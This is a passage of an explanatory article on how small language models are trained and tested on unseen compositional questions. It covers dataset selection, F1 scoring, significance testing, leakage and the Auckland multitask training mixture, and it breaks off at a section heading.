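# Training small language models to answer compositional questions they have not seen: methods, tests and limits

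## What an unseen compositional question asks of a small model

Most question-answering programs now rely on a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Some questions need only one fact, but compositional questions require the program to combine several facts or calculate with several numbers. A question is unseen if it comes from a collection that was not used to train the model. Very large models can answer many unseen compositional questions, but how well models hundreds of times smaller can do so is an open question. Hartill, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied this at the University of Auckland in *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, and Hartill (2024) extended the work in a doctoral thesis of the same title.

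### How the model learns to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

P(w₁, …, wₛ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₛ | w₁, …, wₛ₋₁)

A generative model writes by using these probabilities to pick a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating until the answer is complete. The network calculates the probabilities by combining the input with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to make the right tokens more probable. A model's size is the number of parameters it has.

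Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Its central mechanism is self-attention, in which the network computes how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them in proportion. The network can therefore relate a word in a question directly to a sentence far away in the same input. BART, which Hartill used in most of his experiments, has one half that processes the entire input and another that generates the answer. GPT models have only the generating half.

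Training happens in stages. In self-supervised pretraining, the training program hides words in a text and the model has to restore them, so nobody needs to label the data. Next, in supervised multitask pretraining, the model trains on inputs paired with correct outputs from many tasks at once (up to 93 in the Auckland work), in the hope that the skills carry over to tasks outside the mixture. Fine-tuning also uses inputs paired with correct outputs, but takes them from the training portion of the same dataset on which the model is later tested.

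That last practice makes good scores hard to interpret. Hartill points out that the training and test portions of language datasets often contain duplicates. Even without duplicates, a model can benefit from the writing style of an annotator who contributed to both portions. The Auckland definition therefore counts a question as "unseen" only if its whole dataset is disjoint from the training datasets. This does not guarantee that the content is new, since two separate datasets may contain very similar questions. Hartill and colleagues call a test "partially seen" if it shares its form or some of its material with the training mixture.

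In zero-shot use, the model's input contains no worked examples from the test dataset, and in few-shot use it contains a handful. The parameters stay fixed in both cases. In *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026) use "zero-shot" more loosely, for a system whose parameters they never updated but whose prompts they designed using labelled observations.

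### What counts as compositional

Hartill and colleagues require an unseen compositional question to be one that the model is unlikely to get right by repeating an answer it memorised from a similar training example. Answering it must also require reasoning over a text, with at least one operation that involves more than one textual fact or more than one number.

This is a working definition, since no general one was available. The classical principle, as the linguist Barbara Partee formulated it, is that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the syntax combines them. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) observe that this principle is empty without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning, and that researchers who test neural networks have interpreted it very differently. They therefore split the notion into five separate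 tests: whether a model can recombine familiar parts, whether it can handle sequences longer than any in training, whether it builds meanings up locally, whether it gives the same output when a synonym replaces a word, and whether it favours rules or exceptions while learning.

Compositionality is harder to define for ordinary language than for arithmetic, where (3 + 5) is 8 wherever it appears. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, call this local compositionality and contrast it with sentences such as "She hated bananas and she liked dates", where only the rest of the sentence shows that the dates are fruit. A definition strict enough for arithmetic excludes much of English, and loosening it enough to cover English leaves it hardly constraining anything.

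The Auckland definition avoids this dispute by describing the question and the training data, and it leaves open what happens inside the network. Whether a question is compositional therefore depends on the model. One model may need two steps to answer a question that another can answer by repeating a near-copy from its training data. Hartill made this more explicit in 2024 with a revised wording, under which a question is compositional if neither a memorised answer nor any single document from the available sources is likely to settle it. The revision suits questions that need several documents, but the 2023 wording better covers counting and arithmetic, where one paragraph can contain all the numbers and the model must still calculate the answer.

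### Two questions, step by step

"Did Aristotle use a laptop?" comes from Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, who collected yes/no questions of this sort. A sound route to the answer has three steps:

1. Find when Aristotle lived. He died in 322 BC.
2. Find when the laptop appeared. The first ones date from the early 1980s.
3. Compare the dates. Aristotle was dead some 2,300 years before there was a laptop to use, so the answer is no.

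None of the steps is hard, but the question is awkward because its wording mentions neither dates nor lifetimes. Geva and colleagues call it implicit and contrast it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which spells out the same steps. Their rule of thumb is that a question is implicit if describing the steps requires content words that the question lacks. The obvious decomposition, asking which items Aristotle used and then checking for a laptop among them, fails because no encyclopedia has such a list. The missing words also make searching harder, since a passage on Aristotle's life shares little vocabulary with a question about laptops.

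The example also has a weakness as a test. A model that merely associates ancient philosophers with the absence of electronics will answer "no" too, and the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it.

The two look-ups in the Aristotle question are independent. In other questions, one look-up depends on the result of another. One question from Hartill's thesis is when women got the vote in the country that the Rhine separates from the homeland of the composer of *Aschenbrödel*. To answer it, a model has to find the composer's homeland, then the neighbouring country, then the date. Researchers call each step from one document or fact to the next a hop.

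The second worked example supplies all its facts at the start. It comes from a dataset that Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, built from Wikipedia passages rich in numbers, many of them reports of American football games. The question is how many field goals the teams scored in the first quarter. According to the passage, the Lions scored first with a 23-yard field goal, the Buccaneers tied the game with a 38-yard field goal and then took the lead, and the Lions responded with a 28-yard field goal. The model has to:

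1. find every scoring event in the first quarter;
2. keep the field goals and drop the play that put the Buccaneers ahead;
3. count what is left, which gives 3.

The answer, 3, does not appear in the passage, and the numbers that do appear (23, 38 and 28) are all wrong, so a model that has learned to copy a plausible number from the text will fail. Dua and colleagues documented this behaviour in an older system. When asked how much more a painting sold for than its $12 million estimate, the system returned the sale price, $16.3 million, instead of the difference, $4.3 million.

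### Facts, combination and form

The painting example shows that finding facts and combining them are separate abilities, which a single accuracy score does not distinguish. The system found a correct and relevant fact, the price, but failed to combine it with the other one. A different system might be able to subtract perfectly but never find the price. A system can also reach the right result and be marked wrong because the scoring program does not accept the form of its answer.

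A model may fail to answer a question because it has not stored a fact or because it cannot recall one it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in several phrasings and in both directions. The strongest models stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall a quarter to a third without writing out their reasoning. For small models, the main problem is storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither stored nor could answer questions about fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion.

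That shortage matters more for compositional questions, which need several facts at once. If a model knows 15 per cent of the facts in some area, and whether it knows one fact is independent of whether it knows another, it will know both facts needed for a two-fact question about 2 per cent of the time. The odds are better for real questions about famous subjects, because recall also rises with how often a topic occurs in the training data, as *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found across 38 models.

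Tests of compositional questions mainly aim to measure the ability to combine facts, which is also the hardest ability to isolate. One way to isolate it is to give the model a text that contains all the necessary facts. Missing knowledge then can't explain a wrong answer, though the model may still have given its answer in the wrong form.

Failures of form are easy to underestimate. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical situations. When the model had to name the letter of the right option, it scored 51.5 per cent, which is about chance. When the researchers instead took the full answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, it scored 67.4 per cent. Form may not explain the whole 16-point gap, because judging each answer separately is a somewhat different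 task from choosing between two on a list. But an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family did better by letter (86.5 per cent) than by probability (76.3 per cent), which suggests that naming a letter is a separate skill that the smallest model had not mastered. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a mobile app, describes failures of form in practice, with small models translating the field names of a data format into another language or cutting the output off in the middle.

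Hartill and colleagues found that numerical skill and the ability to recognise unanswerable questions did not transfer reliably to unseen datasets unless the training mixture included examples in a sufficiently similar format. A low score on an unseen dataset may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as much as weak reasoning.

### Why small models get a text to read

A model can answer from knowledge stored in its parameters or from a context, which is a text supplied with the question. Researchers usually give small models a context because these models have limited capacity to store facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a Transformer stores between 2 and about 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 440 million parameters, the size of Hartill's, could hold at most about 110 to 200 megabytes of facts, and only if its parameters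 were used for nothing else. Hartill notes that BART does poorly on questions without a context, particularly those that don't paraphrase something from training.

The context supplies the facts, so the task becomes reading comprehension, in which the model has to select and combine them. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can use facts in a context even if it cannot recall them. They trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from ordinary text and the other from text in which placeholders had replaced most names of people, places and organisations. The models trained on text with placeholders could recall almost no facts unaided, but they read slightly better than their counterparts when given a context. At 1.7 billion parameters, they scored 59.8 per cent against 55.9 on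 a standard reading test. At 360 million, both scores were low and the gap was narrower, 22.0 against 20.3. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each benchmark, so the result does not show how such models perform on unseen datasets.

How well the model answers then depends heavily on the text it is given. Researchers call the text a gold context when it is known to hold the needed evidence, and a retrieved context when a search system found it. A retrieved context may hold all, some or none of the evidence. In Cohen and colleagues' retrieval tests, an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 86.1 out of 100 when the search had found the right passage, and 54.3 when it had not.

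### Why anyone uses a small model, and what "small" means

Hartill's setting is a single workstation with one large consumer graphics card and no dependable internet connection. Such conditions occur in vehicles, at remote sites, and in offices whose material is too confidential to send over a network. Cost is another motive. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, puts the cost of running a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a model with 70 to 175 billion. Phones impose even tighter limits. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (MNN Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a 300-million-parameter model that takes up 173 megabytes and writes up to 466 tokens a second on a recent iPad. Running a model locally helps protect privacy but does not guarantee it. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that logs and disks can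 leak as well.

In 2023, Hartill and colleagues used "smaller" for models with 400 million to 1 billion parameters, but the term now covers larger models too. Shirali and colleagues report that published upper limits for a small model now lie at roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while other authors define a small model as one that runs acceptably on consumer hardware. Sood and Savelka cite one study that goes up to 30 billion. They reserve "tiny" for models below about 3 billion, the most that fits comfortably in a device with 8 gigabytes of memory, and this category includes the models Hartill and colleagues used.

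Li distinguishes skills such as reasoning and following instructions from stored facts. Newer training methods have fit these skills into ever fewer parameters, but they have not done the same for facts. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall rose with size, and release date made no detectable difference to recall among models of the same size. A 2026 model of Hartill's size may well reason better than BART did, but it still needs the context.

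## Choosing held-out datasets and scoring the answers

Researchers testing whether a model generalises have to choose the test questions before training, because they cannot remove a dataset from a model afterwards. A dataset usually comes in three portions: one for training, one for checking progress (the development set) and one for the final test. In a test of generalisation the model trains on none of them, so even the training portion can serve as a test. Hartill and colleagues use the 2,290 training questions of StrategyQA in this way, to make their results comparable with those of other zero-shot studies.

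They chose six datasets by four criteria. Together, the datasets had to require varied reasoning over text and numbers. A person with a web browser and no special knowledge should be able to answer most of the questions, and the questions should tend to be compositional. Other researchers also had to have published comparable results. The drawback of this last criterion is that well-known datasets are the most likely to appear in other people's training data.

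Holding out the questions does not help if researchers tune their settings on the answers. The Auckland search system ranks sentences by a weighted sum of two relevance scores, and the best weight ranged from 0 to 0.9 across the training datasets. Hartill and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.5 for the main experiments, because finding the best value for the test datasets would have meant using those datasets' labelled evidence.

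### The six datasets

| Dataset | Sample question | What the model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery? | Work out the unstated steps: battery type, material, melting point, comparison | Yes or no |
| CommonsenseQA | Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet? | Weigh everyday knowledge about each option | One of five options |
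| DROP | How many adherents were left after the establishment of the Bulgarian Exarchate? | Take 75 per cent off 60,000, using figures from a passage | Number, date or words from the text |
| IIRC | How many different directors did Prada work with in 1976 and 1977? | Notice what a paragraph leaves out, find it elsewhere, then count | Number, words from the text, yes/no or "no answer" |
| ARC-DA | Water freezing is an example of what? | Apply school science | Short free text |
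| MuSiQue | What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | Follow a chain of two to four look-ups | Short free text |

For StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues gave each question writer only the title and short description of a Wikipedia page and the answer the question should have. They rejected a question if at least four of five fixed models answered it correctly, or if all three models that they kept retraining on the growing collection did. More than half of the questions failed this filter. The 2,780 that remained take about three steps each, and people answered 87 per cent of a sample correctly.

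Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA* from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday relations between concepts. They took three concepts with the same relation to a fourth, such as a waterfall, a bridge and a valley, which are all places on a river. For each of the three, workers wrote a question that it answered but the other two did not, and then added two more wrong options. The options are therefore close in meaning, and a single retrieved fact is rarely enough to answer the question.

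Dua and colleagues also filtered easy questions out of DROP by letting workers submit only questions that an existing reading system got wrong. In a sample of 350 DROP questions, 28.8 per cent needed subtraction, 18.2 per cent a comparison and 16.5 per cent counting. Two thirds of the answers in the training portion are numbers.

Readers can answer a DROP question from the supplied text alone, but outside such tests they often have to look further. Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *IIRC*, therefore showed question writers a Wikipedia paragraph and the titles of the pages it links to, but not the pages themselves. In the sample question, the paragraph names the directors of three of the actress's films, and the linked articles on two more films name the rest, for a total of five. Because the writers had to guess what the linked pages contained, about 30 per cent of the questions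 had no answer there.

ARC-DA consists of science exam questions without their multiple-choice options. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, asked five workers to answer each question in their own words and discarded questions that made no sense without the options. Of 7,787 questions, 2,985 remained, with nearly three accepted answers each. A database of explanations for the original exam questions lists an average of six facts per question, even though some questions look like plain recall.

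In earlier multi-hop datasets, a model can often skip a hop. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) addresses this weakness and gives the example of a question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The model should first identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut. But the supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so the model can find the answer without knowing who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

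If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability at most pᵏ. A shortcut that guesses the last step alone, with probability r of being right, works better whenever r is greater than pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and four steps, pᵏ is about 0.41, so a shortcut that succeeds half the time scores higher than following the chain.

To remove such shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues built their questions from single-step questions in five older datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to the first was a name that occurred in the second. They then deleted that name from the second question and kept the pair only if a strong model could no longer answer that question. They also filtered out questions that the model could answer without any text. In the sample question, Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and the currency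 there is the pound sterling.

### Why two of the datasets are only partially seen

ARC-DA and MuSiQue do not meet the strict definition of unseen. The Auckland training mixture includes the multiple-choice version of the ARC exams. The ARC-DA test questions come from the test portion of ARC, so the model has not trained on those questions, but it has trained on others with similar subject matter and style.

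The overlap is larger with MuSiQue. Hartill and colleagues trained both the search system and the answering model on its training portion, and also trained the answering model on SQuAD, one of the five older datasets from which MuSiQue was built. They tested on the development portion, which by design shares no single-step question, answer or paragraph with the training portion. The test questions are therefore new but take a familiar form. The separation may not be perfect. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) excluded 22 of the 19,938 training questions because they matched a development question or part of one, though so few matches could hardly change a score.

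### One question, up to three versions

To tell missing knowledge, failed searches and failures to combine facts apart, Hartill and colleagues run the same questions with different contexts:

- **Question only.** The score shows what the model can recall or guess unaided.
- **Gold context.** An error here points to a failure to select or combine the facts, or to answer in the right form.
- **Retrieved context.** The model depends on the search system, as it would in practice. The gap between this score and the gold score estimates how much is lost through imperfect search.

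Only StrategyQA has all three versions. CommonsenseQA has no version with gold context. The IIRC, ARC-DA and MuSiQue datasets have no question-only version. DROP has only the version with its own passages, because its questions make no sense without them.

The gold score depends on how researchers prepare the gold context. The Auckland study has two main models: Base, trained on 79 tasks, and Base+RATD, trained on the same tasks plus 14 retrieval-augmented training datasets, which pair questions with whatever text the search system returned. On StrategyQA, Base scored 51.6 per cent with the question alone and the same with full gold paragraphs, but 72.8 per cent with short notes that state the relevant facts. Much of the selecting is already done in the notes, and the paragraphs are sometimes incomplete, so the paragraph score alone is weak evidence that the model cannot combine facts. When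 Geva and colleagues checked the paragraphs that one worker had matched to each of 100 questions, they found enough evidence for 79 of the questions.

Unanswerable questions are also hard to score, because a question may have an answer in one text but not in another. One IIRC question asks who was mayor of New York City when a ship moved to the Genoa–New York route. Annotators marked it unanswerable because the linked article on the city named only the current mayor. Hartill and colleagues ignored the links and searched all of Wikipedia, about 35 million paragraphs, so their system could find the right name and still score zero. In their gold version, they paired each unanswerable question with the opening paragraph and one or two random ones. Base+RATD scored 92.8 on unanswerable questions in that version and 2.6 with retrieved text, which often contained an answer or appeared to.

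### Turning an answer into a score

Most of the datasets accept free text, so the scoring program has to decide how close an answer is. The usual measure is F1, which compares words after removing punctuation and articles:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the correct answer

F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "Hifikepunye Pohamba", the second president of Namibia, and the model writes "President Pohamba". Each answer has two words and they share one, so precision and recall are both 0.5 and F1 is 50. If the model writes just "Pohamba", precision rises to 1 and F1 to 66.7, though most people would accept either answer. If a question has several accepted answers, the program uses the one that matches best. The dataset's score is the average over all questions.

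F1 ignores word order, so "from solid to liquid" gets full marks when the correct answer is "from liquid to solid", as Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues point out. They also had people rate the answers of their ARC-DA models. The best model scored 81 with the raters but 61.4 by F1, largely because the lists of accepted answers are incomplete. Two other models both scored 75 with the raters but 59.6 and 55.4 by F1, so a difference of four points in F1 can correspond to no difference that people notice. Hartill and colleagues list the 61.4 under "accuracy" in their comparison, which makes the older ARC-DA model look worse than it was.

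Numbers need a stricter rule because ordinary F1 can give a wrong number partial credit. For the IIRC question about directors, the correct answer is "5 directors", but "4 directors" would score 50 for the shared word. Dua and colleagues introduced a rule that gives a mismatched number zero, whatever the other words are. The Auckland study applies this rule to every dataset it scores by F1. Some DROP answers consist of several items, such as the names of three villages. The scoring program pairs each predicted item with a correct one and averages the results, so a model that names two of the three scores (100 + 100 + 0) ÷ 3 = 66.7.

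For yes/no questions, the answer has to match the correct word and must not include the opposite one. If the correct answer is "yes", "yes" scores 1, while "no", "yes and no" and unrelated answers such as "lithium" score 0.

For multiple-choice questions, the model still writes free text. The program picks the option with the highest F1 score against that text and marks that option right or wrong. If the model answers "on a bridge" to the sample question from CommonsenseQA, its F1 is 66.7 against "bridge" and 0 against the other options, so the program picks "bridge" and gives the full point.

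### Testing whether one model is better than another

A test dataset is only a sample of the questions someone could ask, so a small lead may be luck. Hartill and colleagues check this with the paired bootstrap, which in its common form works as follows:

1. Score both models on the same n questions.
2. Draw n questions at random from this set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some questions will occur several times and others not at all.
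3. Calculate the difference between the two models' average scores on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the better model fails to come out ahead.

The share of draws in which it fails is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this share is below 0.05.

Suppose model A answers 550 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly and model B answers 520. Only A is right on 120 questions, only B is right on 90, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 790. If we resample the questions with replacement many times, A's lead disappears in about 2 per cent of the draws. If the models had answered two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the same lead would disappear about 9 per cent of the time. Using the same questions for both models makes the test more sensitive because questions that both get right or both get wrong add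 nothing to the difference.

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. On DROP's 9,536 development questions, Base scored 40.7 and Base+RATD 40.0, with a p-value of 0.017. The Auckland study reports 18 such comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 would appear significant even if no real differences existed. That is a reason to be cautious about the gap on IIRC with gold context, where the p-value is 0.049.

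The bootstrap also doesn't measure variation between training runs, and the main study compares only one trained copy of each model. For a companion study, *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023), Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues trained three copies on each of two mixtures, changing only the random starting conditions. Average development scores varied by 0.8 points between copies for one mixture and by 1.3 for the other. Those averages cover different datasets, but they suggest that a gap of 0.7 points on DROP could come from variation between training runs alone.

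### How scores mislead

The clearest example is StrategyQA with retrieved context, where Base scored 48.4 per cent, worse than a coin toss, because some of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no". When Hartill and colleagues put "Yes or no -" in front of each question, Base's score rose to 54.9 per cent, while Base+RATD's barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. Base+RATD's lead therefore shrank from 10.5 points to 3.9. The remaining lead is significant, but over 60 per cent of the apparent benefit of the extra training came from answering in the expected form.

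Developers can also build the expected form of answer into a system. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system with checks written for MuSiQue. The checks reject an answer if it is longer than 15 words, repeats a name from the question, or responds to a "when" question without giving a number. They are reasonable, but they use knowledge of the test, so the system's score is not directly comparable with that of a model without them.

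The companion study also found more than 800 exact duplicates in DROP's development set, over 8 per cent of the questions. A duplicated question counts twice in the average, and the bootstrap underestimates the uncertainty because it treats the copies as independent. The main study's DROP scores cover all 9,536 questions, including the duplicates.

Averages across datasets are hard to interpret because chance scores differ. Guessing gets about 50 per cent on StrategyQA's yes/no questions and 20 per cent on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, so a score of 55 is 10 per cent of the way from chance to perfect on StrategyQA and 44 per cent of the way on CommonsenseQA. An average within a single dataset can also hide a weakness. Base+RATD scores 40.0 on DROP overall, but 67.4 when the answer is a single stretch of text and 25.4 when it is a number.

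Finally, a held-out dataset can contain questions that closely resemble the training data. One DROP question asks which type of household was second most common, and the answer is "non-families". A question in SQuAD, which is in the training mixture, asks about the second highest demographic for households and has the same answer. Hartill and colleagues found such pairs by measuring similarity of meaning. The mixture also includes artificial passages about field goals that other researchers designed to improve results on DROP. DROP still counts as unseen under the Auckland definition, even though the model has trained on closely similar material.

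Writing style can also carry over from training questions to test questions. According to Talmor and colleagues, ten of the 122 people who wrote questions for CommonsenseQA produced more than 85 per cent of them. Geva and colleagues reduced the risk within StrategyQA by using different writers for the training and test portions. Neither this nor holding out a whole dataset helps if the people who wrote the test questions also wrote questions for another dataset in the training mixture.

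### How the datasets stand now

Fine-tuned models had nearly saturated CommonsenseQA before the Auckland study. People scored 88.9 per cent, and by 2021 a fine-tuned model with 418 million parameters had reached 91.2. The dataset is still useful for comparing small models that have not trained on it, but it is of little use for comparing strong models.

Errors in labels and ratings also make very high scores harder to interpret. When experts reviewed 100 StrategyQA answers, they agreed with 94, disagreed with two and found no clear answer for four. In CommonsenseQA, two workers checked each question, and it stayed in the dataset even if only one of them chose the intended answer. For ARC-DA, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues estimate that even perfect answers would score only about 90 with their human raters, because some raters make mistakes.

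Leakage is a larger concern for new models than for the Auckland one. BART dates from 2019, before StrategyQA, IIRC, ARC-DA and MuSiQue existed, so its original pretraining cannot have included them, though it could have included the older questions from which ARC-DA and MuSiQue derive. The pretraining of a model released in 2026 could have included all six datasets, which have been public for about five years or more. Developers of large models often look for word sequences that a test shares with the pretraining text, then compare scores with and without the affected questions. They have generally found small differences, but Hartill and colleagues note that this method misses paraphrases.

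Researchers still use MuSiQue, but they test with it in different ways. *ConRAG* (2026) describes its standard set-up, in which each question comes with 20 paragraphs, some of them chosen to mislead. *Compositional Self-Improvement* also uses MuSiQue's own paragraphs, but gives credit only for an exact match with an accepted answer. The Auckland study searched all of Wikipedia or supplied only the gold paragraphs, and scored answers by F1. The MuSiQue results from these works are therefore not comparable, even where they use the same 2,417 development questions. *ConRAG* also covers 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of 192,606 questions, some of which merge two relations into one, so that "father of the father" becomes "paternal grandfather".

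Some newer tests make old questions harder. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) translates the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA into 24 languages and assigns a language to each paragraph at random, so a Portuguese question may depend on one Swedish and one Dutch text. It scores the choice of evidence separately from the answer. When none of the evidence was in the language of the question, answer scores were 10 to 16 points lower than when some of it was, but evidence scores were only 1.7 points lower. Because XHotpotQA translates questions from HotpotQA, which is part of the Auckland training mixture, it would be at best a partially seen test for Base and Base+RATD.

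## Building the multitask training mixture

Once the test datasets are set aside, the next step is to choose which tasks to train on, how to format them, and how often to sample each one. Hartill and colleagues took their input format and many of their tasks from earlier projects, most of which used much larger models.

### How multitask training came to be used for generalisation

*Multi-task Learning with Sample Re-weighting for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2018) reports that simply adding more reading datasets did little to improve performance on the target dataset, but that adjusting how much each dataset counted improved results.

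In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Raffel and colleagues introduced T5, a model that receives every task as text and answers in text, so translation, summarising and question answering can share one network. They also compared training schedules on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning scored 71.4. Training on all the tasks at once, without fine-tuning, scored 67.3, and multitask training followed by fine-tuning scored 71.0. Adding the multitask step before fine-tuning therefore lowered the score by only 0.4 points. But T5 had trained on every task in the comparison, so these scores don't show how well it would handle unseen tasks.

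In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) trained T5 on eight datasets and tested it on 12 it had not seen. The training datasets covered four formats: copying words from a passage, answering in free text, choosing from options, and answering yes or no. The 11-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7 on the unseen datasets, while the best of six models each trained on a single dataset averaged 45.8.

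Much of that advantage came from giving answers in the right form. A model trained only on SQuAD, where every answer is a stretch of the passage, scored between 0 and 2.4 on the three held-out yes/no datasets, while UnifiedQA scored between 60 and 81. Across the other nine datasets, UnifiedQA averaged only slightly higher than the SQuAD model, 56.4 compared with 55.6. Model size also mattered. The 770-million-parameter version of UnifiedQA scored 60.9 on CommonsenseQA and 24.6 on DROP, compared with 76.2 and 32.5 for the 11-billion-parameter version.

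Two 2021 projects put an instruction before each training example, hoping the model would learn to follow instructions for new tasks. Sanh and colleagues trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter descendant of T5, on dozens of datasets with several wordings for each. It matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on most of its held-out datasets, but its most broadly trained version scored only 54.4 per cent on StrategyQA, barely above chance. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN, with 137 billion parameters, on about 60 datasets. It did well on held-out types of task, but the same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. In 2022, Chung and colleagues found that instruction training helped Flan-T5 at every size from 80 million parameters up, though it helped the larger models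 more.

UnifiedQA-v2 (2022) returned to plain questions without instructions and roughly tripled the number of datasets. In Hartill and colleagues' comparison, it scored 57.9 per cent on StrategyQA with 11 billion parameters and 51.6 per cent with 770 million. So when they began, most of the evidence for multitask training came from models at least ten times the size of theirs.

### One text format for every task

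The Auckland models start from BART, which has 440 million parameters, and use an input format adapted from UnifiedQA for every task. The question comes first, followed by a line-break marker, then any answer options, labelled with bracketed letters, then another marker and any context. If the context has several passages from titled documents, each passage normally begins with its title and a colon. Inputs are limited to 512 tokens.

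The correct output is always the text of the answer. For example, one science question asks what photosynthesis produces that helps plants grow, and the options are water, oxygen, protein and sugar. The model has to write "sugar", not "D". This way, a small model doesn't also need to match answers to letters, a skill Qwen3-0.6B lacked in Sood and Savelka's tests.

The input doesn't state the task or the kind of answer wanted, so the model has to infer both from the wording. Hartill and colleagues kept the format fixed and left out instructions to compare different sets of training data. The drawback is that the model can give the wrong kind of answer, which is why putting "Yes or no -" in front of StrategyQA questions improved Base's results so much.

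### Two stages of training

Some of the numerical tasks take far longer to learn than textual question answering. Hartill and colleagues therefore gave them a head start:

1. **Stage 1** has 33 tasks. In 32 of them the model practises basic skills, such as calculating, counting, comparing dates and linking two facts. In the remaining task it restores hidden words in Wikipedia text.
2. **Stage 2** continues from the best Stage 1 model. It keeps the 33 tasks and adds five sets of questions without any context, which makes 38 tasks in Group 1. It also adds 41 question-answering tasks, called Group 2. Group 2 supplies 80 per cent of the examples and Group 1 the other 20 per cent.

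A network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For this reason, Group 1 stays in Stage 2, and restoring hidden words makes up 35 per cent of Stage 1. When Raffel and colleagues removed all self-supervised text from pretraining, T5's SuperGLUE score after fine-tuning fell from 71.0 to 65.4. In the Auckland version of the hidden-word task, the program hides names or noun phrases 65 per cent of the time and random stretches of text otherwise. The model writes out only the hidden words, which takes less computation than rewriting the entire passage, as BART originally did.

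Each stage ran for one million batches of 32 examples on a single graphics card, either an Nvidia RTX 8000 or an A100. The program updated the parameters every four batches, so a stage comprised 32 million examples and 250,000 updates. Every 10,000 batches, it tested the model on up to about 1,250 development questions per task. Hartill and colleagues kept the version with the highest average exact-match accuracy across all tasks. They did not use the six test datasets directly to choose this version, although the development questions included some that they had split off from MusiQue's training portion.

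To test whether training in two stages helped, they also trained a model on all the tasks in one stage, including the 14 retrieval-augmented datasets. It scored 38.2 on DROP, against 40.0 for the two-stage model. On questions with numeric answers, the scores were 22.9 and 25.4. The two-stage model did better, as expected, but there was only one training run of each kind. If the one-stage model also had only a million batches, some of the two-stage model's gain could be due to longer training.

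The 79 tasks of the Base model break down as follows:

| Kind of task | Number | Group | Base's accuracy on development questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions generated from Wikipedia tables | 15 | 1 | 80.2 to 99.9 |
| Database queries to carry out | 8 | 1 | 36.2 to 89.7 |
| Generated exercises with numbers and dates | 8 | 1 | 69.3 to 100 |
| Generated passages with numerical questions | 1 | 1 | 92.4 |
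| Restoring hidden words | 1 | 1 | 22.5 |
| Questions without context | 5 | 1 | 5.4 to 88.8 |
| Gold passages mixed with distractors | 7 | 2 | 56.5 to 88.0 |
| Passages with evidence removed | 2 | 2 | 83.5 and 96.6 |
| Multiple-choice science with retrieved text | 4 | 2 | 59.5 to 77.5 |
| Other existing question-answering datasets | 28 | 2 | 30.0 to 100 |

The count of 79 tasks depends on how one divides the material. Hartill and colleagues split a single collection of database queries into eight tasks by query type, and they count the ARC exam questions once with retrieved text and once without. The mixture therefore has fewer than 79 independent sources of skill, and comparing its task count with those of other projects is not very informative.

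### How often to draw from each task

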